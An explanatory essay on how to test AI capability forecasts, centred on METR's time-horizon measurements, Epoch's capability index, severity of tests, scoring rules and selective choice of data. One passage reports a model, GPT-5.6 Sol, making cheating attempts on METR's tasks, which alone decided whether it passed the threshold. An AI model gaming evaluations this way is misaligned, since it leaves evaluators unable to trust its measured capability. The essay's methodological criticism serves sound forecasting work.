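# How to stress-test forecasts of AI capability: selective data, chosen hindcasts and motivated extrapolation

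## What an AI capability forecast consists of and how such forecasts are criticised

A capability forecast is a claim that AI will reach a stated level of ability by a stated time, usually with a probability attached. Most such forecasts take several years of measurements that follow a regular curve and extend the curve to a future date, much like forecasts of population or sea level.

By late 2026, some of those dates were close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, during 2027. Other people look at much the same charts and don't expect one. Breaking a forecast into its parts makes it easier to judge between these views.

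### The parts of one forecast

The chart behind much of this argument comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, forecast that within five years AI would be capable of automating many software tasks that take a person a month. Their forecast has five parts:

1. A measure: the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.
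2. A set of models: 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2, with a 50% horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes.
3. A fitted curve: exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 207 days.
4. A threshold: 167 hours, or one month of human work.
5. A step from the threshold to a claim about the world: an AI that passes the threshold on METR's tasks will also be able to do month-long software work outside the test.

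The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour and the doubling time is seven months. The best horizon will be two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. Forecasters plot this growth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, so that it appears as a straight line instead of a steepening curve. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the more recent pace at about ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

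Anyone can redo the 2025 forecast by hand. A working month is 10,020 minutes, which is 91 times o3's 110 minutes. That is six and a half doublings, which take 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from o3's release in April 2025 gives the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a slightly later central estimate of mid-2029, which makes sense because they project along the long-run trend line and o3 was above it.

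Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, and partly because of an earlier argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that if an AI could outperform most knowledgeable people at any task, even when those people had a month to do it, it would surpass humans at writing large applications or founding companies. But Kwa and colleagues measured software and research tasks, and they say in a footnote that their forecast is not about the more general AI Ngo described. Many people who shared the chart left out the footnote.

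### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one is to write a faster version of a tool that simulates trading, which takes eight hours. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks and relied on their own estimates.

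Then the models try the same tasks. Each works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps, and it tries each task about eight times (six in METR's later practice). A scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure. Longer tasks bring more failures, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

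Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of twenty to thirty minutes.

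People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with someone new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried some real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

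Another criticism concerns the units. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and take up the same height on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

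By May 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in METR's suite, and METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that November, adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

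### How many benchmarks become one score

The other measure forecasters rely on is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, and no single benchmark can track progress over a long period. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that bad and very bad models both score 0%, good and very good ones both score 100%, and the period in between is now short. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

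The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of results. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and this overlap lets Epoch place easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

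WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI therefore lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A single score can summarise many skills only if they go together, which they do fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a ten-point gain at one point on the scale need not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at another.

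Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds hundreds of mostly unpublished benchmarks. hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI* that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, because few results link the added benchmarks to the public ones. Forecasters nonetheless like to convert scores from one measure to another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Each such conversion has its own error, which the final chart rarely shows.

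### Confidence intervals and hindcasts

A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions, it would contain the true value a stated share of the time. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. Using those two figures in the calculation above gives a date of spring 2028 or summer 2029 for the one-month horizon. Epoch instead reports credible intervals, which contain the value with a stated probability, given the statistical model. Both kinds of interval cover only the errors that the analyst included in the calculation. Kwa and colleagues write that most of their uncertainty comes from questions their interval doesn't cover, namely whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work. Their paper also gives different ranges for when the threshold will be reached. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, while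 the discussion gives an 80% interval that ends in mid-2030.

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by giving it only the data up to some past date and using it to predict what followed, which the tester already knows. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse. They fitted the trend for 2023–2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This agreement is some evidence that the trend is steady, but weaker evidence that a forecaster in 2022 could have predicted 2025.

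### From the threshold to the world

The forecast probably depends most on the last of its five parts, which involves the least mathematics. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that METR's tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria. METR itself had scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which supports the forecast, though even the messier half was not very messy.

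Since then AI companies have published figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress on this work is also fast, but the level of performance is lower. Naam calculates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Projections from the ECI to METR's scale give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, by his calculation. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the doubling time is constant, AI would reach the threshold later but would still reach it. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more damaging to the forecasts.

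### The standard complaints

Economists and climate scientists faced the usual objections long before AI forecasters did. One is that the data were selected. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained that his colleagues fitted many models and published the ones they liked. People who argued that global warming had stopped drew criticism because they often started their charts in 1998, an exceptionally hot year.

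Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the same criticism of METR, citing contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. Companies can also select evidence by choosing what to release. In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A forecast can also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that public models alone could be consistent with one jump and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation.

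Forecasters can also be selective with hindcasts. Critics of climate models said that modellers had tuned the models to the twentieth-century record and then presented the good fit as a test. A forecaster can get the same effect by trying several cut-off dates and showing only the best result. If a worthless method has a one-in-five chance of passing any single hindcast, and the tests are independent, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of five.

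Critics make two different complaints about error bars and often conflate them. In one, the critic accepts the error bars but objects that the claimed difference is smaller than they are. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier, but with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The earlier model's estimate of about six hours falls within that interval, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

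The other form of the objection is that the error bars are too narrow because the analyst left out a source of error, so noise is mistaken for a real difference. METR, for example, treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where it rests on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty and found that the intervals for individual models widened by 14%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The objection is correct in this case, but accounting for it barely changes the trend. In general, though, showing that a difference exceeds the published interval answers only Lee's kind of objection, because the difference may still be noise if the interval is too narrow.

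Data can also change after publication. Statistical offices revise economic growth figures for years. Weather agencies correct old temperature records for moved stations and new instruments, and critics have accused them of manufacturing a trend. METR also expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the larger suite (METR, 2026). Most results fell within the old intervals. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Revision is usually a sign of care, but an outsider can confirm that only by comparing data vintages, which are copies of the dataset as it stood on each date.

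The most serious criticism is that the forecaster chose the conclusion first, as governments are accused of doing when they assume whatever growth will balance the budget. Witkin comes close to this criticism in writing that METR's chart lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". That remark criticises the chart's audience more than it criticises METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the audience similarly, with some people studying the chart for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration and others for confirmation of what they already believed.

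### Mistaken forecasts and motivated ones

A motivated extrapolation is a projection whose data, curve or assumptions someone chose because they lead to a desired conclusion. The outcome alone does not show whether a forecast was motivated, because an honest forecast can be badly wrong and a motivated one can be right by luck. Naam thinks the best-known charts in the field are wrong by large factors, but calls the people who made them honest and says they did their best before real-world data existed.

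Forecasters can also make honest errors by underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher abandons a forecast that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks near the end of 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time in February of that year. Nothing about the original forecast looks motivated.

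A claim that AI will *not* be able to do something by a given date is also a capability forecast. It too has a measure, a curve and a threshold, and is open to the same criticisms. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the 80% chart looks less ominous. The 80% chart does look less ominous, but in the 2025 data the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, or two to two and a half doublings behind, so requiring 80% success delays reaching any given threshold by about 14 to 18 months. Marcus has a stronger case about 99% reliability, where METR has no measurements and expects a similar trend but has not shown one.

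## Stating the forecast so that it can turn out false

A forecast that rules nothing out can't be proved wrong, however bad its data are. With "AI will soon do a software engineer's job", for example, a believer can stretch "soon" if progress is slow, and a sceptic can narrow what counts as doing the job if progress is fast. The first step in a stress test is therefore for the forecaster, or failing that the reader, to restate the claim precisely enough that a stranger could check it on a given date and find it wrong. The restated claim needs a quantity, a threshold, a date, a probability, a list of conditions, and someone to decide whether it came true.

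### What makes a test worth passing

The idea that a theory must be able to fail goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled that admirers of Freud and Alfred Adler in the Vienna of 1919 could explain any behaviour with the two men's theories. Adler's feelings of inferiority, for example, could explain both why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another dies trying to save the child. The admirers saw this as a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky.

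A forecast that could turn out false may still be too safe to test anything. "The best AI of 2027 will do longer tasks than the best AI of 2025" could have been false, but almost nobody on either side expected it to be, so its success would not show which side was right. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She counts a claim as severely tested only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws. She uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for a pass that the method practically guaranteed.

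One of her examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up to have a statistical model choose their cancer treatment. The model had done well in validation, but a student reported that its developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

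Mayo also distinguishes how well tested a claim is from how probable it is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed well before 2012, but they didn't regard its existence as well tested until that year. A forecast that AI will do month-long work could also be quite probable without having passed a serious test.

Some statisticians do not accept that severity matters. Mayo (2025) answers critics who appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which holds that data bear on a claim only through the probability of the observed data under each rival hypothesis. The two views mostly agree about a forecast whose scoring rule everyone knows in advance. For example, if an outcome had a 95% chance under the forecast and a 90% chance under its rival, seeing it happen barely favours the forecast over the rival.

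### The month-long-task forecast of March 2025

METR's forecast is good to practise on because it is closer than most to a testable form. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) originally put the doubling time at 212 days, and its best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. A scorer should use this version rather than the revision with OpenAI's o3 at the top of the chart, which came out after more data had arrived.

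From one hour to a working month of 167 hours is a 167-fold increase, and the date follows from the number of doublings:

$$\log_2 167 \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings}$$

$$7.4 \times 7 \approx 52 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad 7.4 \times 4 \approx 30 \text{ months}$$

Counting from March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a forecast date of mid-2029, and a four-month doubling time gives September 2027. Seven months is the long-run pace, and four months is close to the 131 days that METR later estimated for models released since 2023.

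Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Their estimate is a little later than the hand calculation because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-run trend line. If progress followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, they estimated that half the probability would fall in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in that trend, which rested on six models.

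Those numbers are unusually clear, but METR's researchers also gave several looser deadlines. The paper's abstract has "within 5 years", which means by March 2030, while a later passage has "before 2032". METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives a deadline of under five years for a large fraction of tasks that take days or weeks. West (2025) posted nearly the same sentence to a forum that day, under the same title, but with "in under a decade". In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the lead author, restated the main result in a note for METR as 167 hours in 2030.

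These deadlines are consistent, because an event before 2030 is also before 2032. But if the horizon first reached a month in June 2031, the abstract would be wrong, the later passage would be right, and the date would be just outside the 80% interval.

| Part | What the March 2025 paper gives | What a scorer still has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% time horizon on software and research tasks | Which task suite, whose human times, how to treat cheating |
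| Threshold | 167 working hours | What counts as one month-long task |
| Date | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Which of the deadlines is binding |
| Probability | 80% for that interval | The chance that the trend itself changes |
| Conditions | The trend continues and carries over to real work | How to tell whether each condition held |
| Who decides | Nobody in particular | A judge, and a rule for missing measurements |

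The gaps in the first row matter more than they appear to. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At seven months per doubling, that shifts the date by about eight months. The treatment of cheating can matter far more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours with cheating attempts scored as failures and over 270 hours with the same attempts scored as successes, so whether the model passed 167 hours depended entirely on the scoring rule.

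The threshold is also vague. METR doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. But Kwa concedes that it is unclear what a months-long horizon means. METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve other people. A horizon that long could mean that an AI can complete such a project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give an employee. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks of that kind. A forecaster therefore has to choose one reading in advance.

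METR is the obvious judge, but it doesn't measure every model. As of its May 2026 update, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Its suite at the time had a ceiling of 16 hours, about a tenth of the 167-hour threshold, so METR couldn't have shown that a model had passed the threshold. METR also had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The forecast therefore needs a rule for what happens if nobody has a usable measurement, such as postponing the decision or naming a second judge.

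### Turning each line into yearly predictions

Nobody has to wait until 2029 for a first result. Starting both lines at one hour in March 2025 gives a prediction for every year:

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| March 2027 | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| March 2028 | 35 hours | 512 hours |
| March 2029 | 116 hours | 4,096 hours |

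The measurements are noisy, so each prediction needs a margin. According to Kwa's note, METR's usual error is about a factor of two in each direction. A forecaster who believes in the seven-month line could predict a measured horizon of 1.6 to 6.6 hours in March 2026 and 5.4 to 22 hours in March 2027. If the line is right, each prediction should have about a 95% chance of being correct.

Mayo's question is how often the predictions would succeed if the line were wrong. Suppose the four-month line is correct and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The 2026 prediction would still succeed about 29% of the time, so its success would be only modest evidence for the slower line. The 2027 prediction would succeed about 0.1% of the time, which makes it a severe test of the slower line.

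Larger errors, such as those for Claude Opus 4.6, would weaken the 2027 prediction. If errors were a factor of four in each direction and the forecaster widened the margin to match, it would be as weak as the 2026 prediction was with the narrower margin. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a work week. Progress was therefore faster than the seven-month line predicted, since the line had reached less than eight hours by then.

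These yearly checks mostly test the pace of growth, which is the right thing to test because the forecast date is more sensitive to it than to the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculate that the month-long horizon would arrive 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long, but only 0.6 years later if the measured horizon were half as long. A tenfold error in the measured horizon would move the date by about two years.

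Forecasts of slow progress need a table too. One argument for a slowdown, found in the paper itself, is that training models to act in many steps may have given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, after which growth would slow. Someone who believes that should state what doubling time they expect and in which year.

Sceptics can also turn the common view that AI lacks judgment into a testable forecast. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of them useful. A sceptic could forecast, with 80% confidence, that the same staff will find fewer than one in ten useful if the exercise is repeated at the end of 2027. That forecast depends on human opinion, but it is testable because it specifies who will judge the evaluations, the threshold and the date.

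### How forecasts avoid the test

The simplest way to make a forecast hard to prove false is to leave its end point undefined. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people draw the line in very different places. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. Ngo's one-month standard is far lower, so "AGI by 2030" could be true by his definition and false by the other. Forecasters can avoid this problem by replacing "AGI" with a milestone that has thresholds, as AI 2027 did with its "superhuman coder".

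Most vagueness in AI forecasting is probably ordinary caution, though Popper called vague prediction a soothsayer's trick. A writer who calls a scenario "plausible" may only want to avoid overclaiming, but the claim isn't refuted if the events don't happen, and the writer looks prescient if they do. Forecasts that say something "could" or "may" happen have the same problem.

Leaving out the probability is a milder version of this problem. In its announcement, METR was "fairly confident" of one to four doublings a year. That range rules out a horizon below 2 hours or above 16 hours a year later, and allows the month-long horizon to arrive at any time from early 2027 to mid-2032. But "fairly confident" might mean 70% or 95%, and a miss would be unremarkable at 70% but embarrassing at 95%.

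The conditions attached to a forecast are the biggest obstacle to proving it false. The 80% interval from Kwa and colleagues assumes that the trend continues and that progress on METR's tasks carries over to real ones. The first condition comes close to making the forecast true by definition, since a trend that continues will reach any threshold more or less on schedule. If 2031 passes without a month-long horizon, anyone can say that the trend broke and so the forecast wasn't wrong.

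The paper also lists reasons why the trend might bend. Better training for long tasks would probably speed it up, limits on computing power would slow it somewhat, and AI that does AI research would speed it up. These caveats are sensible, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing them in advance, but together they could explain almost any outcome. The claim about AI research is the most useful because Kwa and colleagues say it should apply once horizons reach tens of hours. If doubling times don't shorten after that, that would be evidence against the claim.

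The condition about real work has no such marker. The condition was reasonable, since none of METR's tasks involved other agents and very few penalized a single mistake. But whether Naam is right that progress isn't carrying over depends partly on how much of it the forecast required to carry over, which nobody had specified. A forecaster could have written, for example, that the length of the tasks agents complete with a 50% success rate in a company's own research would double at least once a year.

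Another remedy is to put a probability on each condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the trend holds, a 90% chance of a month-long horizon by early 2031 if it does, and a 60% chance that the result then carries over to real work. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38%, and the overall forecast is slightly higher because the trend could also speed up. This forecast no longer depends on the trend holding, because it already includes the chance that the trend breaks.

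Forecasters can make a new forecast after a miss, but adding conditions afterwards doesn't change the fact that the old one failed. Popper thought Marx's theory of history began with testable predictions that turned out false, and that its followers then saved it by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence. In AI, someone who predicted rapid progress might claim after the deadline that the forecast had assumed more computing power. A sceptic who said AI could not do a task might decide, once it has, that the task never required real reasoning.

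### Testing a scenario or a wide distribution

A scenario writer can fairly object that one event shouldn't be enough to refute a scenario. Scenarios help people plan, and they can be useful even if their events never happen, just as a fire drill is worth holding in a building that never burns down. But a scenario that isn't presented as likely is not evidence that its events will happen. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If it depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

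If a forecaster spreads the probability of an arrival date over twenty years, no single date in that range refutes the forecast, but the forecaster's record over many questions can still be good or bad. One test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated whenever half the events happen, even though those answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

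The Brier score rewards both calibration and informative answers. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Kwa and colleagues' interval implies roughly a 10% chance of a month-long horizon by late 2028, 50% by late 2029 and 90% by early 2031. The score depends on when the horizon arrives:

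$$\text{mid-2029:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0.1-0)^2 + (0.5-1)^2 + (0.9-1)^2\right] = 0.09$$

$$\text{mid-2028:}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0.1-1)^2 + (0.5-1)^2 + (0.9-1)^2\right] \approx 0.36$$

An arrival in mid-2028 would therefore give the distribution a worse score than an uninformative forecast would get. The distribution gave that outcome a one-in-ten chance, so this result alone would not refute it, but several such scores in a row would be strong evidence of poor forecasting.

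The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Nguyen and Fithian used several such rules to check their re-estimated time horizons, which predicted held-out results better than METR's originals.

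Scoring a forecaster requires many independent questions, which a capability forecast rarely contains. The three questions in the calculation are effectively one, because a single arrival date settles them all. Adding thresholds on the same curve wouldn't help much, since one year of fast progress would bring them all forward. A forecaster with only one curve should add questions that the curve doesn't settle, such as whether METR's staff will find an AI-designed evaluation useful.

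## Checking which models, years and tasks were chosen

Once someone has stated a forecast precisely, the next step is to check the data behind it. A forecaster chooses which models to include, when the trend starts and ends, and which tasks to test. Other reasonable choices might give a different slope.

To check whether the choice of data skewed a forecast, a reader can write down the forecaster's rule for including data, list everything that meets the rule but was left out, and refit the line with those points added. The reader can also refit the line with each original point removed in turn. If the doubling time barely changes, the selection made little difference, whatever the forecaster's motives. If it changes a lot, the forecast should give the whole range of results.

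### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

*AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018, is a good case to practise on. They estimated training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, and found that in the largest training runs it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. They argued against being confident that the trend would soon stop.

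Amodei and Hernandez included results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. This is a sensible rule for tracking the largest runs, but it selected models partly for their unusually high compute. Their chart included only about fifteen models.

The chart began with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and its highest point was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. The 300,000-fold increase between them is a little over 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.3 months, so these two models alone give almost exactly the published figure.

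In 2021 Alexander Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 300,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | 1.5-fold | 53 months |
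| AlexNet (2012) | GPT-3 (2020) | 450,000-fold | 4.8 months |

AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute because it learned by playing millions of games against itself. Growth therefore looks very fast in a trend that ends with it and almost flat in one that starts with it. Someone who wanted to show that growth had stopped could have started the trend in late 2017, much as people who denied global warming started theirs in 1998. Lyzhov had a good reason to start there, because he was testing whether the published trend had predicted the years that followed.

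The formula for a fitted line explains why the ends matter so much. If *x* is each model's date and *y* is the logarithm of its compute, the least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})\,y_i}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where *x̄* is the average date. The further a model is from the average date, the more it affects the slope. Suppose there are six models, one a year, and compute really doubles every six months. If the last model used ten times more compute than the trend would suggest, the fitted doubling time falls to 4.8 months. If the first model was also ten times too low, it falls to 4.1 months. A tenfold error in the third model would only change it to 6.3 months.

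The best remedy for selective data is more data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the very large models that companies began building in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, repeated the analysis in 2024 and found that compute grew four to five times a year, or doubled every five to six months.

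In a five-year forecast, doubling every 3.4 months gives growth of about 200,000-fold, while doubling every six months gives about 1,000-fold. Amodei and Hernandez stopped at the newest data they had, which happened to include an outlier. Nothing suggests that they picked their dates to get a fast trend.

### Start dates and record-setters on METR's chart

The doubling time of METR's time horizons also depends on the start date. The table shows three published doubling times and how long each implies it would take to get from a one-hour horizon to the 167-hour threshold. The first comes from METR's original task suite and the other two from the version released in January 2026.

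| Models included | Doubling time | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 4.2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years |

A late start date isn't necessarily cherry-picking. If progress sped up in 2024, models from 2019 are little help in estimating the current pace. But a trend over fewer years rests on fewer models, and METR's first estimate of the faster pace used only six. *METR Time Horizons* takes the faster pace as a sign that AGI could be about three years away, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It expects reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to take up a sizable share of compute spending by then and so be unable to keep growing as fast. A forecaster who starts in 2024 should therefore give a reason for that year and show the results of starting in 2023 and 2025.

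The earliest data points affect the trend less than one might expect. Thomas Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Drawing a straight line from GPT-2 to o3 exaggerates the effect because it ignores every model in between, but even then the doubling time ranges only from 5.4 to 6.7 months.

METR also selects models by their results. The trend line in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes only models with a longer horizon than every earlier model. This is the right rule for a forecast about the best available AI, but it favours lucky measurements. If METR tests four equally good models and its usual error is a factor of two in each direction, the highest result will be about 1.4 times too high on average.

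If METR tests about the same number of models every year, that bias is constant and does not affect the slope. If METR went from testing one strong model at a time to four, the bias would add about half a doubling over the whole period. That is small compared with the eleven or twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3, but not compared with the two or three in a single recent year. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks and their errors tend to go in the same direction.

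The list of missing models should include those that METR hasn't tested and those that companies haven't released. For example, thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an estimate of the recent speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The list should also include any points that a forecaster left off a published graph. One complaint about AI 2027 was that it left out such points.

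### How few long tasks there were

A model's time horizon depends mostly on tasks near the length at which it begins to fail. In 2025 the best models were failing at tasks of one to four hours, and Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* then mistakenly gave 14 as the size of the whole test, which had 170 tasks.

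Goel's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 59-minute horizon was the starting point for METR's first forecast. The model succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, so its 50% horizon should have been longer than an hour. But it failed all the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. There were only six of these, mostly from computer security contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking because the skill is dangerous, in which case the company's safety policy partly explains the shorter horizon.

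METR had also published descriptions of its tasks, so a company could buy or write similar ones for its models to practise on. Goel points out that companies already have commercial reasons to train on machine learning and security tasks, which make up most of the relevant group. He doesn't accuse anyone of doing so to look good on the chart. Such training would still make the chart overstate how capable models are at other work. If companies train harder on these tasks every year, the chart would also overstate how fast models are improving at other work.

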